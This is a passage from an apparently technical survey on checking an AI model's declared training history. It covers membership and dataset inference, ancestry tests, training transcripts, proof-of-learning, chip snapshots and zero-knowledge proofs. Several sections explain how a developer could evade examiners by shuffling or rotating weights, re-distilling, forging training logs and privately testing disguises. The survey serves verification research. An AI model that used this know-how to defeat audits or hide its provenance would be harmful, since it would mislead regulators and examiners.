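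The test also revealed a false statement about training data. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but the model's probabilities followed the order of the ordinary Pile (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). An examiner could detect this only because the developers had published both data orders. Examiners can't use the test to search for an unknown dataset, and a match links the model to a whole training run, not to any one document in it.

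### Estimating the data mixture from two sets of weights

The methods so far need particular texts to test. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, instead estimate what share of the fine-tuning data came from each of several known domains. Their method, from July 2026, uses the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned one:

1. Blend the two sets of weights in 15 proportions, to stand in for the missing checkpoints between them.
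2. At each blend, take sample texts from every domain and calculate how strongly training on each text would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model.
3. Average the results by domain and convert them into shares, using either a fixed formula or a small neural network trained on models with known mixtures.

The tests used BERT and the smallest GPT-2, with four text collections and 40 known mixtures of each. The errors in the table are average differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0.046 means 4.6 percentage points.

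| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference, added up by domain | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

Huang and colleagues write that even the fixed formula beat every baseline, but their figures show this only for GPT-2. The GPT-2 results are modest, since the lowest error is still two thirds of the error from guessing equal shares. The domains were categories within one collection, such as news topics or the star ratings of reviews, and each model trained on only 5,000 examples. The experiments don't show whether WARP could separate web text, code and scientific papers in a large model with several stages of training.

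WARP would almost certainly fail if only one of the two models were transformed, because it subtracts and blends their weights position by position. Huang and colleagues didn't test this case. When Wang shuffled the hidden units of an MLP block, its weights became nearly perpendicular to the originals, which makes the difference between them about 1.41 times as long as the weights. Instruction tuning in Wang's eight pairs changed the weights by at most 15.6%, so the change from shuffling would be at least nine times as large as the change from training. The blends would also average unrelated units, so their gradients would carry little information about the data.

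An examiner could fix this by first aligning the fine-tuned model with its base, which is usually feasible after light training. If the developer had applied the same reordering or rescaling to both models, the version that blends weights linearly would need no fix, because the change in the gradients cancels the change in the weights, and WARP's normalization removes any overall change in scale.

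### What further training and distillation remove

In the table, the entries for canaries and rephrasings after distillation are inferences from how the methods work, not experimental results.

| Evidence | Function-preserving transformation | Further training | Re-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership and dataset inference | No effect | Fades gradually | Conflicting results |
| Canaries | No effect | Probably fade gradually | Probably lost, unless the teacher writes them out |
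| Private rephrasings | No effect | Probably fade gradually | Probably much weaker |
| Training order | No effect | Can survive trillions of tokens | Not tested |
| WARP | Fails until aligned | Mixes all stages since the base model | No base model to subtract |

Banaei and colleagues tracked the effects of individual documents through training. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Late documents kept more of their effect, but it was smaller initially because the learning rate was falling. These two trends nearly cancelled out, so early and late documents were about equally detectable in the finished model.

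After the official supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning turned the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUROC for single documents fell from 0.767 to 0.697. The drop was largest for StackExchange posts, from 0.962 to 0.745. The reference model went through identical post-training, which favours the examiner. An examiner who doesn't know the developer's post-training recipe would have a worse reference.

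Evidence of training order in an OLMo model survived another 2.3 trillion tokens of training. A test could still match the model to the order of its first pass through the data, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴, but it needed 256 million tokens of queries. A developer can weaken dataset inference more directly by also training on the comparison texts, so the examiner must keep those texts private.

Studies conflict on whether distillation passes a teacher's memorized training data to its student. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that the student memorized only 18 of the 1,955 examples that the teacher had memorized and an ordinarily trained model had not. But *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) found that students trained on a teacher's translations reproduced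 more of the original training data than models trained on that data directly. Exact matches were 3.4% higher, and extractive memorization, in which a model produces a whole training translation from only the beginning of the source text, was 57% higher.

A student model can carry evidence of its teacher's training data even without word-for-word memorization. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed that membership inference on a teacher's private data can succeed through the student, most easily when the two models' training sets are similar. A student that predicts a collection of virology papers suspiciously well may therefore have learned from a teacher that trained on them, without having trained on any of them itself.

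## Why the same weights can fit several histories

A model's good score on virology papers could come from its own training or from its teacher's. This is an example of *underdetermination*, meaning that several histories fit the available evidence equally well. Sometimes a better test can distinguish them, but sometimes the weights don't contain the information any test would need.

### Many histories, one set of weights

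Even a model with a single weight can reach the same final value through different training histories. Suppose each training step moves the weight towards the batch average, covering a fraction of the distance equal to the learning rate.

| History | Starting weight | Learning rate | Batches | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 0 | 0.5 | (1, 3) | 1 |
| Different data | 0 | 0.5 | (0, 4) | 1 |
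| Two steps instead of one | 0 | 0.5 | (0, 2), then (1, 2) | 1 |
| Same data, one example at a time | 0 | 0.268 | (1), then (3) | 1 |
| Different starting model | 2 | 0.5 | (0, 0) | 1 |

An examiner who has only the final weight can't tell which row gives the true history, even though the rows disagree about ancestry, computation, data and procedure. *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (Sober and Steel, 2013) makes the same point about evolution. Even if the past fully determines the present, nobody can infer the past from the present unless each possible past state leads to a different outcome.

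Further analysis can't fill the gap. *Mutual information* measures how much, on average, one quantity reveals about another. If a history produces weights, the developer disguises them, and the examiner calculates a score from the disguised file, the *data processing inequality* says that

I(history; score) ≤ I(history; disguised weights) ≤ I(history; original weights)

A better test can recover more of the information that the weights hold about their training history, but never more than they hold. This limit applies only to information that comes from the weights file. A training log or related models can provide more, which is why comparing a model with its alleged parent reveals much more than studying it alone. Sober and Steel note that we may learn more about a remote ancestor with a hundred living descendants than about a recent one with only two. An examiner who can get several of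 a developer's models should therefore test them all.

A rival history also has to be plausible, not just possible. Sober and Steel judge evidence by the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. In their example, an observation has a probability of 0.96 if the past state was 0 and 0.02 if it was 1, so the ratio is 48. They cite a suggested convention that a ratio of 8 separates strong evidence from weak. Independent training could in principle give two models thousands of similar hidden units in the same order, but this is so improbable that an examiner can ignore that history.

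Some similarities separate histories better than others. Whales and fish both have fins because fins help with swimming, so the resemblance is weak evidence of common descent. Sober and Steel credit Darwin with the observation that useless similarities are better evidence. By the same reasoning, a matching order of hidden units is better evidence of shared history than good answers from both models, which may have nothing else in common. The order serves no purpose and is very unlikely to match by chance. However, a developer can change a useless feature without making the model worse.

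### What a random transformation erases

Suppose a developer picks one transformation uniformly at random from a family, such as all reorderings of a block's hidden units. *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (Chiu and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) uses a general result that shows exactly how much this random choice hides. The result relies on a *maximal invariant*, a quantity that stays the same throughout each orbit and differs between any two orbits. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) gives a simple example for reorderings, where the maximal invariant is the collection of items without their order.

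The argument has two halves:

1. The examiner can calculate the maximal invariant from the disguised weights and will get the same value as from the originals. Whatever it reveals about the history therefore survives.
2. Within the orbit, the disguised model is equally likely to be anywhere, regardless of where the original was. Someone who knew only the maximal invariant could take any model from that orbit, transform it at random, and get a file with exactly the same distribution. The disguised file therefore reveals nothing more about the history than the maximal invariant does.

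For example, suppose training leaves three units with the weights 5, 2 and 9. After the units are randomly shuffled, an examiner can't tell whether training left them in that order or as 2, 9 and 5. The examiner can still distinguish this model from one that training left with 5, 2 and 8.

Disguising a model's weights can erase evidence of its history while removing only a tiny share of the information in the file. Specifying one order of the 11,008 hidden units in a LLaMA-2 7B block takes about 132,000 bits, while the block's weights occupy 2.2 billion bits at 16 bits each. Randomly shuffling the units therefore erases the equivalent of 0.006% of what the file stores for that block, but this includes all the evidence behind the order test's exact p-value. Similarly, a random rotation of the residual stream erases the inherited coordinates that Zhang and Goldstein expect training to leave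 in place.

Aligning the models doesn't recover this evidence, because the order or rotation the examiner finds is now random. The examiner can still measure how close the two models are after alignment.

The first condition for this result is that a uniform random choice exists, which requires the family to be finite or *compact*. Reorderings and rotations qualify. Rescaling by any positive number doesn't, because no probability distribution over the positive numbers stays the same under rescaling. A developer who multiplies each unit's incoming weights by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 leaves a hint of the original scale, since weights of length 1 end up between 0.5 and 2, and weights of length 10 between 5 and 20. But the developer could erase the scale by giving every unit's incoming weights the same length, as some canonical forms do.

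Second, the examiner must know which family of transformations the developer could have used to disguise the weights. If the developer uses a wider family than the examiner assumed, the property the examiner treats as invariant may change, and only properties that the whole wider family preserves are dependable.

Existing fingerprints also keep much less information than a maximal invariant, so two models with similar GhostSpec fingerprints may lie in different orbits. A better fingerprint could distinguish such models.

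### Substituting the training data

The second reason is that different data can push the weights in the same direction. A training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, and many batches can have nearly the same average.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examines how different training data can produce almost the same weights, and how this affects *unlearning*, the removal of someone's data from a trained model. It compares training to building a Lego castle with borrowed blocks. If two friends lent identical blocks, nobody can tell from the castle whose block went where. The paper shows that a developer who has kept every checkpoint can sometimes replace the batches in a training log with others that lead to almost the same checkpoints. The log then appears to show that the model never trained on the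 removed examples, although nobody has retrained it. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies the idea to disputes over whether a particular example was in the training data.

A false training log could pass inspection if the weights it records differed from the recomputed ones by no more than rounding can explain. Repeating a genuine training step rarely gives exactly the same weights, because graphics chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding. An inspector who recomputes a step has to allow for this.

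In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured both kinds of error in four small networks, the largest with 5.7 million weights.

| Replaced in the log | Number format | Mismatch compared with ordinary rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 32-bit or float16 | At least 10,000 times as large |
| Whole batch | BF16 | About 100 times as large |
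| One example in a batch of 100 | BF16 | Similar, or about 10 times as large |

An inspector could easily detect the replacement of whole batches. A single replaced example is harder to detect because the other 99 in the batch stay the same and because large models commonly use BF16, a low-precision format. The mismatch varies during training and is smallest when the model already predicts the replaced example well, since that example then has little influence on the step.

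The result also depends on how much error the inspector allows. With deterministic settings, Suliman and colleagues got no error on the original type of chip, but an error of up to 10⁻⁶ on another. An inspector who allowed only 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest developer with different hardware, while a looser threshold would make it easier for a false log to pass.

An exact substitute would pass at any threshold. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* proves that none exists for a single classified example in a fully connected network. Larger batches can have infinitely many if the data can take any numerical values, but nobody has an efficient way to find substitutes that are also valid data, such as images whose pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255.

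In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) show that, under certain conditions, approximate substitutes make up a share of the space of possible inputs that is at most proportional to ε^((d−r)/2). Here ε is the permitted mismatch, d is the number of values in an example, and r depends on the model. If d − r is 100, halving the permitted mismatch shrinks this limit by a factor of about 10¹⁵. They infer that a false log would have to use unusual data, which an inspector could spot with statistical tests. That inference is less secure than the calculation, because natural images also make up a tiny share of all possible images, so rare substitutes needn't look strange. Their theory also treats data as continuous, whereas text consists of separate tokens.

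All these checks require the intermediate checkpoints and the batches. An examiner with only the finished weights has no training step to recompute, so the developer doesn't even need convincing substitute batches. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can verify the process used to remove data, but can't tell from the weights alone whether the data was removed.

Evidence about training data can still be useful when several histories fit the same weights. Training on other data could in principle make a model favour a canary it never saw, but this is very unlikely because the canary is chosen at random. Thudi and colleagues show that a rival history can exist, but the examiner still has to judge how probable the evidence would be under that history.

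### Reaching the same capability with less computation

The third source affects claims about computation. A model's abilities don't reveal how much computation produced them, because the amount required keeps falling. Estimates of how fast it falls differ widely:

- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found an improvement of roughly 2 to 6 times a year.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at several times a year, and possibly ten or more.
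- Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3 to 60 times.

The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least computation any model has needed to reach an existing level of capability. The paper combines the trends for different levels using subjective weightings, so the figure is one of several possible readings of the data.

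The table starts with a capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

Suppose a developer presents a model with this capability after two years and declares that training used less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The declaration is false at the slowest rate, but at the fastest rate the developer could have trained the model with 1/360 of the computation the cap allows. The examiner would need to know the best method available to that developer, which may be unpublished.

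A single yearly rate may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes save more computation in larger runs, so a rate estimated from the largest models could overstate the savings in a run of 10²² FLOP.

Distillation further widens the range of possible histories, because a student model can acquire abilities that someone else's computation produced. Inspecting the weights doesn't help much, since most signs of training length stop changing early in a long run.

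### Is the weakness fundamental?

There is a good case that weights will always be poor evidence against a determined developer, because the developer usually acts last. Most of the examiner's tests are public, so the developer can run them privately before submitting a model. Suppose each attempt to disguise a model by further training has a 5% chance of evading a test. If the attempts were independent, 50 of them would give a 92% chance that at least one succeeded, and the developer would submit that one.

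Re-distillation is the more serious problem because the student inherits no weights from the teacher, so even a better ancestry test would not work. Any behaviors the two models share can also have an innocent explanation.

However, no known disguise hides a model's history completely without added computation or a loss of quality. Function-preserving transformations take almost no computation but leave the invariants intact, while training to lower a score and re-distillation both require computation and tend to produce a weaker model.

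A disguise also has to defeat every test the examiner uses. If a disguised descendant has a 30% chance of escaping each of five tests, its chance of escaping all five is 0.2% if the tests fail independently, but still 30% if they all fail on the same models. Real tests fall somewhere in between, so an examiner gains more from adding a different kind of measurement than another fingerprint of the attention weights. The examiner also has to make each threshold stricter, because using five tests that each have a 1% false-alarm rate could lead to accusing up to 5% of innocent developers. Even very different ancestry tests, however, all fail on a re-distilled model.

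The developer can't change the weights after submitting them, but an examiner who keeps the file can apply tests that nobody had invented when the developer prepared it. For example, a developer who reordered a model's hidden units in early 2023 would have defeated a plain comparison of weights, but the gate–up test could now expose the copy. The developer therefore has to guess which traces future tests will use. Disguising the weights may also leave traces outside them, such as chip use, payments, staff who know about it and gaps in the training records.

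These arguments weaken some claims more than others. For claims about copied weights, the problem seems practical, because better tests keep detecting inherited structure and disguises that remove it take substantial resources. For the claim that a developer used no other model, the problem seems fundamental, because a re-distilled student and an independently trained model can have equally ordinary weights.

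### What a match and a non-match are worth

This affects an examiner's conclusion through Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before a test by the likelihood ratio to give the odds afterwards.

Suppose 30% of developers who declare their model original secretly derived it from another model. Half of them re-distilled the other model, and half copied its weights. Assume also that an ancestry test detects every copy and never flags an unrelated model. The table shows the results for 1,000 developers.

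| What the developer did | Match | No match |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | 150 | 0 |
| Re-distilled | 0 | 150 |
| Trained independently | 0 | 700 |

Of the 850 developers without a match, 150 derived their models, so a "no match" result lowers the probability of derivation only from 30% to about 18%. Independent developers always get this result and derivers get it half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2, well short of the 8 that the convention requires for strong evidence of independence. To reach 8, the test could miss at most one deriver in eight.

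A match is far more informative. Suppose the test has an exact p-value and the examiner requires it to be 10⁻¹⁰ or lower. Among the 850 developers who copied no weights, the expected number of false matches is 0.000000085, compared with 150 true ones, so the odds in favour of shared ancestry after a match are almost 2 billion to 1. Even if only one developer in a million had copied weights, a match would make the odds 10,000 to 1. But with a threshold of 0.01, nearly all the matches in that population would be false.

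At this point, the examiner should spend the remaining effort on checking the files and seeds, because coincidence is no longer the main worry. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that the examiner had mixed up two files, or that both developers had used the same public code and random seed, the probability that a matched developer had copied weights would be about 99.4%, however small the p-value.

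A "no match" is weaker evidence against derivation if developers expected the test and re-distilled to evade it. It would lower the probability of derivation to 4% if one deriver in ten re-distilled, but only to 28% if nine in ten did. Better ancestry tests give derivers more reason to re-distil, so publishing a very good test could make its negative results less informative. This effect should be weakest for the largest models, because re-distilling them costs the most and is hardest to hide.

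## Checking a declared history against records kept during training

An examiner who has only the final weights must infer the whole training history from them. A *training transcript* gives the examiner the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The examiner can load one checkpoint, repeat the declared steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Several histories may still lead to the same final weights, but the developer has to declare one and show that its steps lead from each checkpoint to the next.

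### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2021 as *proof-of-learning*, to settle who owns a model, since a thief may have the final weights but not the checkpoints that led to them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a procedure in which the examiner checks that the initial weights look random, picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and retrains only the segments between them. The results need to match only approximately, since rounding differs between runs.

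Retraining a few random segments catches large fabrications but often misses small ones. If a share s of the segments is false and the examiner retrains k of them, the chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − s)^k. With 20 retrained segments, this is 88% if a tenth of the segments are false, but only 18% if a hundredth are. Some false segments can also pass the check when retrained, for example when a developer replaces batches with others that push the weights in the same direction.

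A developer hiding a violation is also harder to catch than a thief because, as Shavit points out, the developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the original training cost.

### Using memorization to check a checkpoint

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), propose a test cheap enough to run on every segment. Their protocol, *proof-of-training-data*, requires the developer to give the examiner the full transcript. It relies on the fact that models briefly overfit to whatever they have just trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define

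memorization = average loss on held-out text at W − loss on d at W

In the made-up figures below, the developer declares that certain examples came between checkpoints 7 and 8.

| Checkpoint | Loss on held-out text | Loss on the declared examples | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 3.18 | 3.12 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 3.16 | 3.12 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 3.11 | 3.09 | 0.02 |

The jump at checkpoint 8 and the slow fade afterwards support the declaration. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and in public Pythia models. The pattern was clearer in larger models. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low, but was still visible in the last checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1 billion weights.

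The new tests can cost as little as 1.3% of the original training computation. The examiner samples 1% of the data and needs four loss calculations for each sampled example. Each calculation takes about a third of the computation of a training step on that example, and 4 × ⅓ × 1% is 1.3%. Retraining costs extra, so the examiner reserves it for segments with one of these warning signs:

- Too many of the declared examples look as if the model never trained on them.
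- The loss on held-out text jumps.
- The weights moved much further, or much less far, than in neighbouring segments.

The examiner also retrains some randomly chosen segments. If a developer added undeclared data to every segment, none would stand out, so the examiner needs to know how far honest training would have moved the weights.

To find skipped examples, the examiner measures how much the model's memorization of each example changed over the segment and sets a cutoff that 10% of held-out examples fall below. Suppose 2% of the examples in an honest segment fall below this cutoff. If the developer secretly skipped half of them, the skipped half would behave like held-out text, and the share below the cutoff would rise to about 6%. Dividing 6% by 10% gives an upper limit of 60% on the share skipped.

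### Which false transcripts the protocol caught

Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of false transcript with GPT-2.

| False transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Two separate runs joined together | Caught: the weights jump at the join, and memorization of earlier data stops abruptly |
| Invented checkpoints, blended from two real ones | Caught: the loss can look smooth, but the memorization pattern is missing |
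| Some declared data skipped | Caught, even when the developer skipped only a small share |
| 50% more data of the same kind in one segment, or 5% more of another kind | Missed by the memorization test, but the weights moved unusually far |
| A modest amount of extra data in a few segments | Not reliably caught |

Extra data is the hardest to detect because the examiner can't measure memorization of text nobody has disclosed. Choi and colleagues also warn that a developer might hide the extra movement by secretly lowering the learning rate, a tactic they didn't test. These gaps matter for a declaration that the training text contained no virology papers, because a small collection could fit into a few segments.

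The protocol derives the initial weights and the data order from a hash of the whole dataset, so that a developer can't design data to fit known checkpoints. Changing one character of the data produces different initial weights and an unrelated order, so the developer has to fix the data before learning which weights each batch will update. The examiner can also regenerate the initial weights, which supports a claim to have trained from scratch. A developer could still try many seeds, hoping that one leads to the desired final weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take an impractical number of attempts for most neural networks, though not for simple linear models.

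The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data and nobody can hash it in advance.

### Why the timing of a commitment matters

A developer who prepares a transcript after an accusation knows the final weights and may know which tests the examiner will run. A commitment made during training removes much of this advantage. The developer gives someone else a hash of the data, settings or latest checkpoint, which keeps the contents private but makes any later change to them detectable. Upstage's logs and checkpoints would have been stronger evidence if an outsider had held their hashes from the start.

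In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to each epoch's checkpoints before a random draw decides which segments to retrain. A developer who knew the draw in advance would need to make only those segments genuine. In tests on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, retraining was essential because no statistical detector tested rated fabricated runs that replayed genuine gradient statistics as more suspicious than honest ones.

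Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a more practical system for language models in *Training Witnesses*. It records every update as it happens, including hashes of the data and a compact projection of the weights, and replays about 1% of the updates. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the largest run, on two chips, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. It almost always detected added data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. In the same comparison, the method from Choi and colleagues didn't reliably detect additions.

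The fast version depends on an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't forge or modify it. This assumption seems reasonable for their intended use, a public leaderboard for researchers, but it is a weak basis for an agreement between rival states.

### Snapshots saved by the chips

Under Shavit's proposal, a chip's firmware would pause the work at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory, and store a hash of that copy as evidence where the developer can't alter it. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in other weights beforehand.

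An inspector would later use the snapshot in three steps:

1. Read the hash from a randomly chosen chip and check the chip for tampering.
2. Require the developer to produce the weights that match the hash, and the transcript of the run they came from.
3. Retrain parts of that transcript in a data centre both sides trust, and check that it leads to those weights.

Shavit calculates how many inspections this takes if each chip saves a snapshot about every ten days. If a developer owns 100,000 chips and the limit is 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors need about 3,000 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run at least twice that large within 30 days of its end. For a limit of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, they need about 24,000. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of logging weights on chips as medium and estimate that it is one to five years away. Two difficulties are that the firmware has to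 find the weights in memory and that some chips would need exemptions because the same chips also run other work, such as climate models.

A snapshot shows what a chip was working on, but the examiner still has to connect it to the released model. If the developer only applied a function-preserving transformation after training, matching outputs will link the released model to the last checkpoint in the transcript. If the developer declares the transformation, the examiner can repeat it. Otherwise, the examiner can compare invariants or align the two models, which is easier than usual because the supposed parent is known. Any further training needs its own transcript, starting where the last one ended.

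Re-distillation breaks the link between the teacher's weights and the student's. The student's training code may still refer to the teacher, but if the developer saved the teacher's answers as text, those answers would appear in the transcript as ordinary documents. The examiner would then have to find a snapshot of the teacher on a chip that had trained or run it. Shavit's scheme requires the developer to provide a transcript for every snapshot an inspector finds, including that one. Covering chips that only ran the teacher would require extending the scheme to ordinary use of models, which Shavit suggests is possible.

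### A formal criterion for forged records

Most of these tests target particular attacks, so a new attack may defeat them. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, USENIX Security) instead tries to define what distinguishes any forged record from an honest one. It assumes a forger who has stolen a finished model, has the same data and knows the training method, but wants to do less work than the honest owner did.

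They argue that, under these assumptions, the forger must either invent data or use a training method that steers towards the stolen weights. They expect invented data to differ in distribution from real data. If the forger steers the training instead, the path of the weights depends less on the data, and they prove that the mutual information between the two is lower than in an honest record.

Mutual information is impractical to measure for whole networks, so Chang and colleagues use a substitute. The examiner searches for synthetic data that would reproduce the recorded path, trains new models on that data, and tests their accuracy. Data from an honest path should produce more accurate models. The researchers tested this method on two image datasets and three network designs, with seven forged records in each case. With the largest synthetic datasets, the honest record always scored higher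 than the best forgery, by a factor of 1.07 to 1.41. With smaller ones, a forgery sometimes scored higher.

The result is less useful for checking compliance than for settling ownership. The method picks the best of several rival records, while a compliance examiner usually has only one. A developer hiding a violation has also done the real training and may be willing to use more resources, which violates the method's main assumption. Chang and colleagues note that large language models would add further difficulties, including the computation needed to search for synthetic data.

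### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All the methods that retrain segments require someone to see the data and weights, or a data centre that both sides trust. A *zero-knowledge proof* could avoid this by letting a developer prove a statement about a secret file without revealing the file. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, ZkAudit, in which a developer proves that committed weights came from committed data and later answers an auditor's questions about either, such as how many documents mention a particular virus.

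*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that each training update was correct from proofs that a finished checkpoint has some property. Only proofs of the updates verify a training history, and they require far more computation.

| System | What it proves | Cost | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Every training step | About 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier | Working system for small networks |
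| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A checkpoint's score on text the auditor chooses | 41–59 seconds for 1.1–1.5 billion weights, 131 seconds for 13 billion | Prototype of the main operations |
| Design by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) | Sampled parts of a pretraining run | Estimated 2–10% added to training cost, plus proofs | Design, with some measurements |

At Kaizen's speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by leaving the training process out of the proof. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts them. The proof covers only these predictions, so a disguised copy of another company's model would pass as easily as an original one.

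*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, describes the third design, which does cover the training process. The developer commits to the data, initial weights and model design in advance, and to intermediate results throughout training. Devices on the network separately hash the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks random entries, and the developer proves that the declared calculation produced them. If an error affected 1% of a matrix's entries, checking 4,605 of them at random would miss it about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

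Sampling can also detect undeclared data. If a developer trained on α times as much data as declared, Q random checks of the training inputs would all miss the undeclared data with probability α^(−Q). Seven checks therefore give a 99% chance of detecting a dataset twice the declared size, but a dataset only 10% larger than declared requires 49 checks for the same chance.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one complete training step would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. They expect a mixture of smaller and larger checks over a $100 million run to cost about $326,000. Most of the added cost comes from making chips give identical results every time, which slowed a 7-billion-weight model by 1.6% to 8.2% in their measurements.

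These estimates depend on parts that nobody has built. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the gradient calculation, for a full language model in the number formats that chips use. They call this the riskiest of 13 open problems and say that failure to solve it would force a redesign. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. The basic design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, both common in current frontier models.

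### Runs and ancestors outside the transcript

A perfect transcript proves that the declared run took place, but it can't rule out other runs. Shavit acknowledges that publishing hashed transcripts wouldn't rule out undisclosed models. Chip snapshots help only on chips that have the required firmware, and by 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. Showing that no secret run took place therefore requires accounting for the chips as well as the models. The transcript can also omit work that shaped the declared run. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, deliberately leave out the developer's earlier experiments.

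The other gap is before the first checkpoint. The examiner can regenerate random starting weights from the seed, but if a run starts from an existing model, every later step can be genuine even if the developer copied that model and shuffled its hidden units. Chang and colleagues therefore require a pretrained starting model to have an honest training record of its own. Choi and colleagues list hidden earlier training among the problems a verification protocol should address, and note that the check has to allow for reordered units.

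The chain of records eventually ends, often at a model trained before anyone required transcripts. The examiner must then go back to comparing weights, but can use the starting model included in the transcript. Any match with a hidden parent should be stronger there than in the finished model, because the declared training has not yet changed the weights. If the starting model was re-distilled, however, it would show no match.
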